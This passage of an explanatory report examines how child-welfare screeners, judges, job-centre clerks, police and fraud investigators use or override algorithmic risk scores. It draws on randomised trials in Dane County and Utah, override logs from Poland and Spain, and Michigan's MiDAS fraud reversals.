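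Randomised trials elsewhere give stronger evidence about the effect of scores. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave child-protection workers access to a score and found that access reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. Only 4% of the children in the agency's cases were Black, so the result may not apply to Allegheny County. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a score in 4,752 cases. Showing supervisors the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

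Such trials include a group that receives no advice, which the Allegheny fault could not provide. A technical accident can sometimes create such a group too. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large US county where a constraint in the case-management system affected whether a score was available for a given screening decision.

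### Watching screeners at work

Records show what staff decided but seldom why. Researchers can investigate the reasons through *contextual inquiry*, in which they watch people do their normal work while asking them to think aloud and answer short questions. This depends less on memory than an interview does, and people may reveal habits they would not think to mention.

Cheng and colleagues visited Allegheny County's intake office in July 2021, where they observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Each observation lasted about three hours. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a companion study by the same team, found four influences on how workers used the tool: their knowledge of the case, their beliefs about what the tool could do, pressures and incentives within the organisation, and their awareness that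 its predictions did not match what they had to decide.

Some overrides would appear in a database simply as disagreements with the tool, and make sense only with knowledge of the case. One family had the highest possible score, 20, but the screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have been useless. Another report scored only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because of a combination of alleged drug use, young children, past truancy and dental problems. The screener said one or two of these would not have been enough.

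Workers also had to guess how the tool worked. Many thought it gave families higher scores for using public services, and they adjusted for this. One screener said that a poor family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance. The county's guidance says that receiving benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families, and the county had removed public assistance from the model in 2018. But a supervisor pointed out that other records, such as those from public mental health care, could still raise poor families' scores. Poor families may therefore have scored higher, as the workers believed, but for a different reason. A worker who discounts a high score for the wrong reason may dismiss a real warning.

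The pressures that Kawakami and colleagues describe make override rates harder to interpret. Supervisors had to justify each departure from a mandatory screen-in, so some may have accepted a label they doubted to avoid the extra work or scrutiny. The 21% override rate doesn't measure how often this happened.

A more basic problem is that the tool predicted events over two years, while workers wanted to know whether a child needed help now. One supervisor distinguished safety, which "is more immediate", from longer-term risk. In a blog post about the research, GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, quotes a worker who objects that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker could be right about the present, and an old conviction might still help to predict whether the child is later placed in foster care.

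A screener who overrides a correct score has therefore not necessarily raised a false alarm. A child already in custody may well have a high chance of entering foster care, but that does not make an investigation useful. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by the tool's predictions to scoring players at "a game they are not actually playing". To calculate a detection rate, researchers would first need experts to decide which reports deserved an investigation, using the information available at the time of the call.

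The contextual inquiry covered only thirteen people in one office, who can't represent all screeners, and being observed may have made them more careful than usual (the Hawthorne effect). The researchers also showed workers statistics on racial disparities from 2016 to 2018 before asking how they made fair decisions, which may have prompted some of their explanations. Some workers said they never considered race, while five screeners said they did because they believed that people report Black families too readily. These accounts suggest how discretion might have reduced the gap, but they don't establish that it did so for those reasons.

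### What other practitioners report

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools, two in the United Kingdom and one in an unnamed US county. Nine described combining the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Five described ignoring the tool and one deferred to it, with some practitioners fitting more than one category. Those who ignored a tool often knew little about how it worked, and some rejected it because its results did not match their expectations.

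Only one of the 13 practitioners deferred to their tool, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. Five were not using their tool at the time, so their answers were hypothetical. The others were describing their own behaviour, and people may not notice when they fail to look for contrary information. The practitioner who deferred had initially said that the tool's warning flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and had no worries about, and the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow suggests that this may have been caution about a child's safety instead of automation bias.

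Seven of the nine practitioners who combined a tool with their own judgment also showed signs of bias. Snow asked them about a boy whom the tool rated as low risk, and told them that a very similar child had been wrongly left without help the previous week. Several said they would treat the boy's case more cautiously because of the earlier one. Snow interprets this as bias from a vivid memory, though it can also be reasonable to doubt a tool after a recent mistake.

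*Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases with a score available, which avoids some of the problems of self-report. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they rarely changed a decision to match a score. This supports Snow's finding that deference is uncommon. It also raises the possibility that child-welfare workers disregard correct scores more often than they follow incorrect ones, but measuring that would require knowing which of the disregarded scores were correct.

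## Judges and pretrial risk scores

Researchers who study bail, like those who study child welfare, cannot observe what would have happened after the opposite decision. They have made more progress in working around this problem, partly because some judges have agreed to take part in randomised trials.

### The score and the bail decision

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the case ends. The judge can release them on a signed promise to return to court, or require cash bail, which is money they must deposit with the court before they can leave. People who can't pay stay in jail, even though they haven't been convicted. Someone the judge releases without bail may still be held for another reason, such as an immigration hold.

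Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score before trial. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or sex. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the PSA works in Dane County, Wisconsin. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula then combines these ratings with other considerations to produce advice to release the person or require bail.

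The judge also has information that the score does not include. A police officer's sworn statement describes the arrest, and the defence lawyer may mention a job, a family or long residence in the area. A judge can therefore have good reasons to override a score that is working as designed.

### Two obstacles to scoring a judge

A court can learn whether a person commits a crime after release, but not whether a person in jail would have done so if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the judge's own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

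In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and the police later rearrest 14 of them. A judge following a risk score would have released the same 70, plus 10 of the 30 people the first judge detained. The decisions differ only for those 10 people, and since they were detained, nobody knows what they would have done if released.

The court's records don't show how many of the 10 people whom the judge detained, and the score would have released, would have offended if released. If they had behaved like the people who were released, 20% of whom were rearrested, 2 would have offended and 8 would not, so the score would have made 6 fewer mistakes than the judge. But the judge may have detained them because of threats described in the police statement, which the score does not take into account. If 7 of the 10 would have offended, the score would have made 4 more mistakes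 than the judge.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) filled some of this gap by comparing strict and lenient judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the method. The court assigned cases at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of people whom only lenient judges released therefore gives some indication of what a strict judge's detainees would have done if released. The researchers had to try different assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

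"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, following the paper's algorithm could have reduced crime, which in this study mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

The second obstacle, *omitted payoffs*, is that judges have aims besides prediction. A judge might release a parent at high risk of missing a court date because jail would leave the children without care. Scoring that decision as a failed prediction would be a mistake. Two judges who agree about every defendant's risk can also decide differently because one cares more about preventing crime and the other about keeping people out of jail.

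The problem is smaller where the law narrows the judge's aims. Imai and colleagues note that some states direct judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, while others also include the risk of a new crime and other factors. The problem is larger in sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence and what punishment the crime deserves.

### The Dane County trial

A trial that randomly shows or withholds the score can avoid part of the selective labels problem. Imai and colleagues ran what they describe as the first such trial of a risk score with real judicial decisions. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge the PSA only if the number was even. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part.

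The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The table shows results from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), with agreement rates calculated from the paper's figures.

| Score's advice | Judge's decision | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Release | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
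| Cash bail | Release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge and score agree | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the score in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% when shown it, a statistically significant increase of 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement was therefore not due to seeing the score. If seeing the score never led the judge to decide against it, it changed the decision in just under a fifth of the cases where the two would otherwise have disagreed.

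The trial can show whether the score changed the judge's error rate, but not what that rate is. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as an error to release someone who then offends, or to require bail from someone who would not have offended if released. Only the first kind of error is visible in the records. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same share of people who would not offend if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, needless bail must be lower in that group by about the same amount.

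The totals published by Imai and colleagues allow a simple version of this calculation. Without the score, 22.4% of all arrestees were released and then committed a new crime, and 52.4% were released and did not. With the score, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Both kinds of error therefore fell slightly, by nearly 2 percentage points in total. Total error rose by about 1 point for missed court dates and 2 points for violent crime. All three changes are well within the margin of error of 5 to 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between cases, which can narrow these margins, and also found no significant change.

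The researchers also compared the judge's decisions with a policy of always following the score, which the trial did not include. The outcome is known for people the judge released when the score indicated bail. It is unknown in the opposite case, where the judge required bail and the score indicated release, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible outcomes for those people. The score was harsher than the judge, so most disagreements had a known outcome and these limits were still informative.

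Decisions based on the score alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who doesn't return. For violent crime, it favoured the judge even if needless bail is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent offence. The evidence didn't favour the score at any weighting from 0.01 to 100. Kleinberg and colleagues got a different result, but they tested their own, more complex algorithm against different judges.

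The best rule Ben-Michael and colleagues found, showing the judge only the very highest scores, would have reduced errors by just 1 percentage point. The score may also have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards higher-risk men, but Imai and colleagues treat these findings as suggestive because only 400 of the arrestees were women.

Another weakness is that this definition of error counts bail as correct for anyone who would miss court if released, even if bail would not have changed that. Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of arrestees would return to court whatever the judge decided, 13% would miss court unless the judge set high enough bail, and 20% would miss court regardless. On those estimates, bail would have made no difference to whether the arrestee returned to court in about three-fifths of the cases where this measure counts it as correct. The estimates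 depend on the researchers having data on everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the arrestee's later behaviour. The researchers doubted that they did, since they had no data on what the lawyers said in court, but the results changed little when they allowed for some missing information.

### A second trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges there decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. Judges saw the score for some defendants and not for others. In the table, the last row and the two rows on rearrest are calculated from the published percentages.

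| Per 100 cases | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, as the score advised | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Released against the score's advice | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Cash bail although the score advised release | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| Released and later rearrested | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Released and not rearrested | 16.1 | 20.6 |
| Judge and score agree | 42 | 48 |

The Utah judges were much harsher than the score, whereas the Dane County judge was more lenient. Showing the score led the Utah judges to release about 5 more people in every 100 without bail. By the reasoning of Ben-Michael and colleagues, needless bail fell by about 4.5 cases per 100 and releases followed by a rearrest rose by about 0.8, so total errors fell. Showing the score improved decisions if one needless bail is at least a fifth as bad as one release that ends in rearrest.

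Imai and colleagues examine this dependence in more detail for Utah. They vary the weight given to the burden of imposing bail, to a crime committed despite bail, and to regret over bail that turns out to have been unnecessary. Giving more weight to the burden of bail favours showing judges the score, but for many combinations of weights the data are inconclusive.

They also argue that a risk score is too narrow, because it predicts what someone would do if released but not whether bail would change it. Some people would offend either way, and for others bail could lead to a rearrest that would not have happened after release. A "triage score" would take both possibilities into account. The researchers describe the method but have not built such a score for any court, and officials would first have to agree on the values.

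### Which judges improve on a score

The Dane County trial involved only one judge, so it could not measure differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied the overrides of 62 judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of these judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it and others did worse.

To find out why, the researchers searched the case reports for facts the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. Adding these facts to a model improved its predictions of the more successful judges' decisions. These judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or with aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address is a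 weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or offend.

Both groups of judges used information the algorithm lacked, so extra information did not improve decisions by itself. Judges also seem to have needed to know which facts to act on. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just 62 judges, but courts could test the idea by telling judges which of their reasons for overriding the algorithm have predicted outcomes in the past.

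Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a different decision, sentencing in Virginia, where the state introduced a risk tool in 2003 to divert low-risk people from prison. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, judges often overrode the tool. The convicted person's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while being Black was associated with longer ones.

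The racial pattern could reflect prejudice, and it resembles the selective adherence that researchers tested among Dutch officials. But real court cases, unlike vignettes, can also differ in ways other than race. Overrides based on age are not necessarily mistakes either. A judge may accept that a young person is at high risk of reoffending but still think they deserve a shorter sentence. Such a consideration, which the risk score does not measure, is called an omitted payoff.

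The tool's influence in Virginia also faded over time. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed its recommendations consistently, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature wanted to imprison fewer low-risk people, so by that standard judges followed the tool too little.

Laboratory experiments avoid both obstacles, because participants only have to predict and researchers can choose past cases with known outcomes. Green and Chen (2019) gave lay participants a risk score and asked them to predict what defendants would do. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these participants predicted more accurately than people without the score, but less accurately than the score alone. The score also affected predictions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

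The lay participants would have done better by copying the score, as the food-assistance caseworkers would have by copying their chatbot. This doesn't mean judges should copy their scores, because in Dane County the judge deciding without the score required unnecessary bail less often than following the score alone would have. Judges also have information and aims that a prediction task leaves out, so the laboratory result is better evidence of how people combine a score with their own forecast than of whether a judge is right to override a score.

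### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the "available empirical evidence does not suggest over-reliance" by judges. They cite frequent overrides, the lack of a significant effect on errors in Dane County and the tool's fading influence in Virginia. They call for longer studies and note that high-quality research covers only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

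The evidence suggests that judges do not defer to the advice wholesale. The Dane County judge overrode a quarter of it, and the Utah judges overrode about half. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the Dane County judge followed 70% of the advice, but that figure is how often the judge agreed with the advice without having seen the score.) However, a judge who overrides half the advice may still follow much of the advice that is wrong.

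A small average effect can also result from larger changes that cancel out. In Dane County, the judge released 705 people when shown the score and 705 when not shown it. But when the recommendation was bail, showing the score reduced the share of people released from 57% to 48%. When the recommendation was release, showing the score reduced the share who had to post bail from 15% to 11%, although that smaller change could be due to chance. The score seems to have made the judge harsher towards some people and more lenient towards others.

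Errors can cancel out in the same way. The Dane County trial, like the Los Angeles debt trial, compares only totals, so the advice may have caused new mistakes while correcting others. The trial's margin of uncertainty is several percentage points, so it cannot rule out a modest overall rise in errors either.

When Utah judges did not see the score, they released 1.3 people per 100 cases who were later rearrested and for whom the score-based advice would also have been release. When judges saw the score, the figure was 2.1, an increase not easily explained by chance. If a rearrest means that the advice to release was wrong, showing judges the score made them follow more wrong advice. It also made them follow more right advice, and that increase was larger, from 12.0 to 15.9 people per 100 cases.

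Seeing the score did not make judges measurably worse at resisting advice that was too harsh. When they could not see the score, they released 4.1 people per 100 cases against its advice who were not rearrested, compared with 4.7 when they could see it. The Utah trial therefore shows some over-reliance on lenient advice, but also a larger benefit. A rearrest is an imperfect sign of a wrong release, since bail might not have prevented it. Across everyone in the trial, including those who had to post bail, the rearrest rate rose only from about 16% to 17%, a difference that could be due to chance.

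Researchers still cannot calculate a detection rate from these figures because of the selective labels problem: they don't know how many of the people who had to post bail would have been rearrested if released. As in Allegheny County, low deference may also mean that people are ignoring the score rather than catching its mistakes.

### When one judge sees cases with and without the score

The Dane County trial may understate the score's influence, because the same judge decided every case and seeing the score in some may have changed how the judge handled the rest. For example, a judge might learn from the score that old convictions matter less than expected, and then apply that lesson when the score is absent. This would make decisions with and without the score more alike. Drug trials do not normally have this problem, because giving one patient the drug does not affect patients in the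 control group.

Raji and Liu focus on the possibility that judges respond to a score differently depending on how often they see it. Suppose a judge would disagree with the score in 30 of every 100 cases. The judge defers to the score in 20% of these disagreements when the score is new, but in 60% after getting used to seeing it in every case. In an experiment that shows the score in half the cases, the judge might defer in 40% of disagreements, so the score would change 12 of every 100 decisions in which it is shown. If the court then adopted the score for every case, it would change 18 of every 100.

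A trial that halves the number of high-risk warnings can also overstate the score's influence. A judge may be able to act on only a limited number of warnings, and would then respond to a smaller share of them if every case came with a score. In a third version of the model, judges lose trust as they see the score make mistakes, so the result depends on how accurate the score is.

Raji and Liu simulated these patterns with the Dane County data and imaginary judges. For some groups of defendants, changing how often each judge saw the score changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten. The simulations show how much could go wrong if judges behaved as modeled, but they are not evidence that the real judge behaved that way.

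Imai and colleagues tested whether giving the judge the score in earlier cases affected later decisions, and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected the effects they describe. The test reshuffles which earlier cases had the score, but about half of them have it in every reshuffle. If the judge was responding to that overall share, it would make no difference which cases had the score.

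Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, ask which effect a trial should measure and distinguish four. For judges, these would be as follows.

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Global | A judge who has had the score in every case, and one who has never had it |
| Immediate | A judge seeing the score for the first time, and one who has never had it |
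| Habituation | A judge who has had the score in every case, and one seeing it for the first time |
| Skilling | A judge who has just lost the score after always having it, and one who has never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. If a score leads judges to make 5 more correct decisions per 100 at first, but they later stop checking it and make 7 fewer, the global effect is 2 fewer correct decisions per 100. A short trial might measure only the initial gain. The skilling effect matters if the system fails or the court cancels the contract, because judges may have become worse at deciding alone by then.

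The Dane County trial does not directly measure any of the four. It compares a judge's decisions with and without the score, but the judge had already seen the score in about half of the earlier cases. The Utah trial has a similar problem because it randomised defendants, not judges. The problem is common. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, most of them in medicine, only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time.

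One proposed alternative is to randomise judges instead of cases. Some judges would always have the score, some never would, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing a judge who has just started with one who has had the score for a year would show whether judges check it less as they get used to it. This design would give less precise estimates for the same number of cases. It would also need many judges willing to take part, so a trial with a single judge, like the one in Dane County, could not use it.

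## Records of override and reversal in Poland, Spain and Michigan

Few agencies let researchers randomly choose which officials see a score, as the courts in Dane County and Utah did. But many log how often officials change a system's output, and some have had to reopen thousands of past decisions. These records cover more cases than most experiments, and the decisions in them had real consequences. They are harder to interpret because nobody designed them as a test.

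### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. Staff asked set questions in a computer-based interview, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the total score determined a person's group, and the group determined which kinds of help they could apply for.

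The ministry intended the profile as advice, and clerks could accept or refuse the result the software calculated. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if they overrode a result.

The ministry wanted clerks to have the final say, but it also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standardised way. Overrides worked against the second aim because they relied on the clerks' own judgment, which the tool was supposed to replace. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the rollout, reports that policy-makers promoted the tool as "objective", in contrast to the "subjective" assessments of frontline officials.

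There was no list of correct profiles, so nobody can say how many results were wrong. But the override rate is the highest possible share of results that clerks corrected, since some overrides may not have fixed a mistake.

Highest possible detection rate = override rate ÷ share of advice that is wrong

Clerks overrode 1% of profiles, so if 10% were wrong, they corrected at most a tenth of the errors. They could have corrected half only if no more than 2% were wrong, and a short scored interview is unlikely to be that accurate.

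### Police risk scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers enter details of the case into VioGén, a system the Interior Ministry has run since 2007. VioGén produces a risk score, and each risk level has a set of protection measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers occasionally make discreet checks on women at the lowest levels and give those at the highest an alarm button. Judges can also use the score when they consider restraining orders.

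Officers can raise the score by hand if they see a higher risk. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. Spanish officials also gave it in a New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The two later sources may be repeating the 2014 result. All three predate VioGén 2, which Spain introduced in early 2025, so they don't show how often officers override the current system.

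The direction of an override matters as much as its frequency. The Basque police have their own tool for the same purpose, and one official told AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* that officers can increase its assessment but never reduce it. This rule makes sense if leaving a woman unprotected is much worse than protecting one who doesn't need it. But an officer who thinks a score is too high can't record the disagreement, so the score appears in the log as accepted, and the log can reveal only errors in which the score was too low.

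The outcomes are worrying but don't show whether officers relied too much on the score. According to Interior Ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of women VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk have reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women the system had assessed. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

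More than half of the women killed had low scores, but the scores could still have been informative if far more women had low scores than high ones. Suppose that 90,000 women have low scores and 1 in 2,000 of them is killed, while 10,000 have high scores and 1 in 250 is killed. There would be 45 deaths in the first group and 40 in the second, even though a high score means eight times the risk. Judging the scores would require knowing how many women were at each level, and the 98 reviewed cases don't include that information.

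It is also unclear which low scores officers should have raised. The most useful comparison would be between women with the same automatic score, those whose score an officer raised and those whose score was left unchanged. If officers were good at spotting hidden danger, the women whose scores they raised should have been at greater risk of another attack. But as with bail, the decision affects the outcome used to assess it, because those women also received more protection. That may have prevented some attacks and made the officers' concern look exaggerated.

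### Four explanations for near-total acceptance

Polish clerks accepted 99% of algorithmic results, and Spanish officers accepted 95%. These rates have at least four possible explanations: the advice may be good, officials may be following it even when it is wrong, they may lack the time to check it, or they may believe they aren't allowed to disagree. The acceptance rate alone cannot show which of these apply, but other data could.

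| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The advice is good | Experts decide a random sample of the same files without seeing the advice, and mostly reach the same result |
| Over-reliance | The experts often disagree with the advice, and the officials had the evidence, time and authority to do so too |
| Lack of time | Officials open fewer documents and override less often on busy days |
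| Lack of authority | Officials record a different judgment before the advice appears, but then accept the advice, especially where a supervisor reviews overrides |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. In Poland, AlgorithmWatch's account points mainly to a lack of time and authority. If that is right, a course on automation bias would have changed little. Eticas concludes from the Spanish figure that the police leave the decision to an algorithm. That may be right, but supporting it requires evidence about the cases in which officers should have decided differently.

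Data on workload and opened documents should be easy to collect, because case-management software often records them already. Having experts decide files again takes much more work, particularly when errors are rare, because the sample then has to be large.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan decided tens of thousands of cases again after a system called MiDAS had accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. As background, Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 economic crisis, and that the state's auditor found the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

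*Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020, describes how the system worked. One contractor had recommended automation to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they considered it too punitive. That reluctance may have protected some claimants from false accusations.

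MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported for each 13-week quarter. If an employer did not report wages week by week, the system spread them evenly across the quarter. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks, lose the job, and truthfully claim benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the worker would seem to have hidden earnings in every week of the claim.

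The system then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. If no answer arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded intentional fraud by default. It also recorded intentional fraud if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they denied intent. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire.

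The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings made since October 2013. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total number of reversals.

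| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% (43,928) |

The better-known figure of 93%, which Carr repeats, comes from earlier in the review, when the agency had examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

The agency says that in most reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. The table therefore measures errors about fraud, which carried the heavy penalties, not errors about eligibility.

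### Could an investigator have noticed?

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement. The agency upheld 7,582 fraud findings and reversed 6,872. It also published the reasons, which most override logs omit.

| Reason for reversal | Share of the 6,872 reversals |
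|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The agency contacted the claimant and obtained new information | 15% |
| Information arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeal body had returned the case | 0.5% |

Only the 5% of cases with no overpayment, about 340, look like mistakes an investigator could have found by reading the file carefully and applying the agency's own rules. In the largest group, the investigator would have had to reject a method the agency used routinely and the US Department of Labor disallowed only later. In the next two groups, the file lacked the necessary facts when the agency made its decision.

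The categories are broad, and investigators may have had more scope than this suggests. They could have asked employers for weekly figures or telephoned claimants. Averaging can also leave visible traces. In one file that the District Court describes, a woman seemed to have earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, a pattern that might have made a careful reader suspicious of the data. (She later admitted fraud while in bankruptcy proceedings, so an odd-looking file does not prove that the accusation was false.)

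The agency also reversed averaged cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. Some of those claimants may have been working while they claimed. A reversal in these cases means that the agency could not support the accusation. That is the right standard for a penalty, but it makes reversals a less reliable measure of an investigator's accuracy.

### Comparing the two groups

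The computer and the investigators handled different cases, which were not assigned at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure the effect of human review. A federal monitoring report found that most of the automated fraud findings it examined resulted from unreturned questionnaires, and the later review overturned every finding based on a failure to respond. If such cases were more common in the computer's group, they would have raised its reversal rate regardless of how investigators handled their own cases.

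The line between cases decided by computer and cases involving staff is also uncertain. In May 2017, the agency said that staff had taken part in about 28,000 of roughly 50,000 cases. By August, it counted 22,589 of 62,784 as referred to an investigator. According to the District Court, the agency also estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings were potentially "auto-adjudicated", but by the August figures, 64% of the reviewed findings were decided by computer. These estimates must use different definitions.

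A staff member's name in the record was weak evidence that the person had judged the case independently. Staff could make a finding by applying the same decision trees as the software. In one man's cases, an employee entered his old questionnaire answers and opened the investigation. About four hours later, the system closed them under the label "batch", which marked an automatic step, but another employee swore to having decided the cases. The agency eventually reversed those findings.

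The review's most serious gap is that it covered only people the agency had found guilty of fraud and left out those an investigator had cleared. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| | Investigators confirm every accusation | Investigators clear 30,000 wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations sent to investigators | 22,600 | 52,600 |
| Wrong accusations among them | 9,900 | 39,900 |
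| Wrong accusations cleared | 0 | 30,000 |
| Detection rate | 0% | 75% |
| Findings later reversed | 44% | 44% |

The reversal rate is the same in both cases, even though investigators approve everything in the first and catch three-quarters of the system's errors in the second. Calculating a detection rate would require the files that investigators closed without a finding of fraud. The 44% figure shows that thousands of false findings got past whatever review took place, which is enough reason not to treat referral to an investigator as a safeguard by itself.

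### Appeals as error detection

The people accused could also detect the system's errors, and they often knew things that no official did, such as which weeks they had worked. An appeal or complaint is in effect a claim to have found a mistake, but it works only if the person learns about the decision, understands it and has the means to contest it.

In Michigan, few people appealed. The agency counted 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed and 4,955 that people had resolved through appeals, or about 7% of the total. Even if all of those appeals succeeded, they caught only about a tenth of the wrong findings. The agency found the rest by reopening cases in which nobody had appealed.

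The District Court gives several reasons for this silence. MiDAS examined claims up to six years old, so many of the accused had long since stopped receiving benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The emails telling them to log in did not mention fraud. The agency sent letters to old addresses and did not update its records when the letters came back. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that they could appeal late for a good reason. Some first learned of the accusation when the state seized their tax refund. Others had at least some chance to find out, since the records show that someone had logged in to their accounts around the time of the notices.

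A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that an agency's decisions are right. The success rate of appeals is better evidence, but it can overstate the error rate, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals, and presents this as a 92% error rate for MiDAS. Appeals alone could not support that conclusion, but the later review reversed 85% of the computer's findings among people who had not appealed, so the appeals had been a fairly good indication of the error rate.

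Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which carries a Detroit Free Press investigation, quotes an April 2014 decision in which a judge blamed a false finding on a "glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency's representative conceded that there had been no fraud. In January 2015, another judge explained that MiDAS could not read documents that claimants had faxed, because the agency scanned them into a separate system. Automated findings continued until August 2015, 22 months after MiDAS launched and more than 15 months after the first of these decisions.

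The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). It had begun to grow before MiDAS started, so MiDAS was not its only cause. Judges corrected cases one at a time, and the agency did not act on the pattern of reversals. If it had counted the judges' reasons for reversal each month, it could have had evidence of a systematic fault within the first year.

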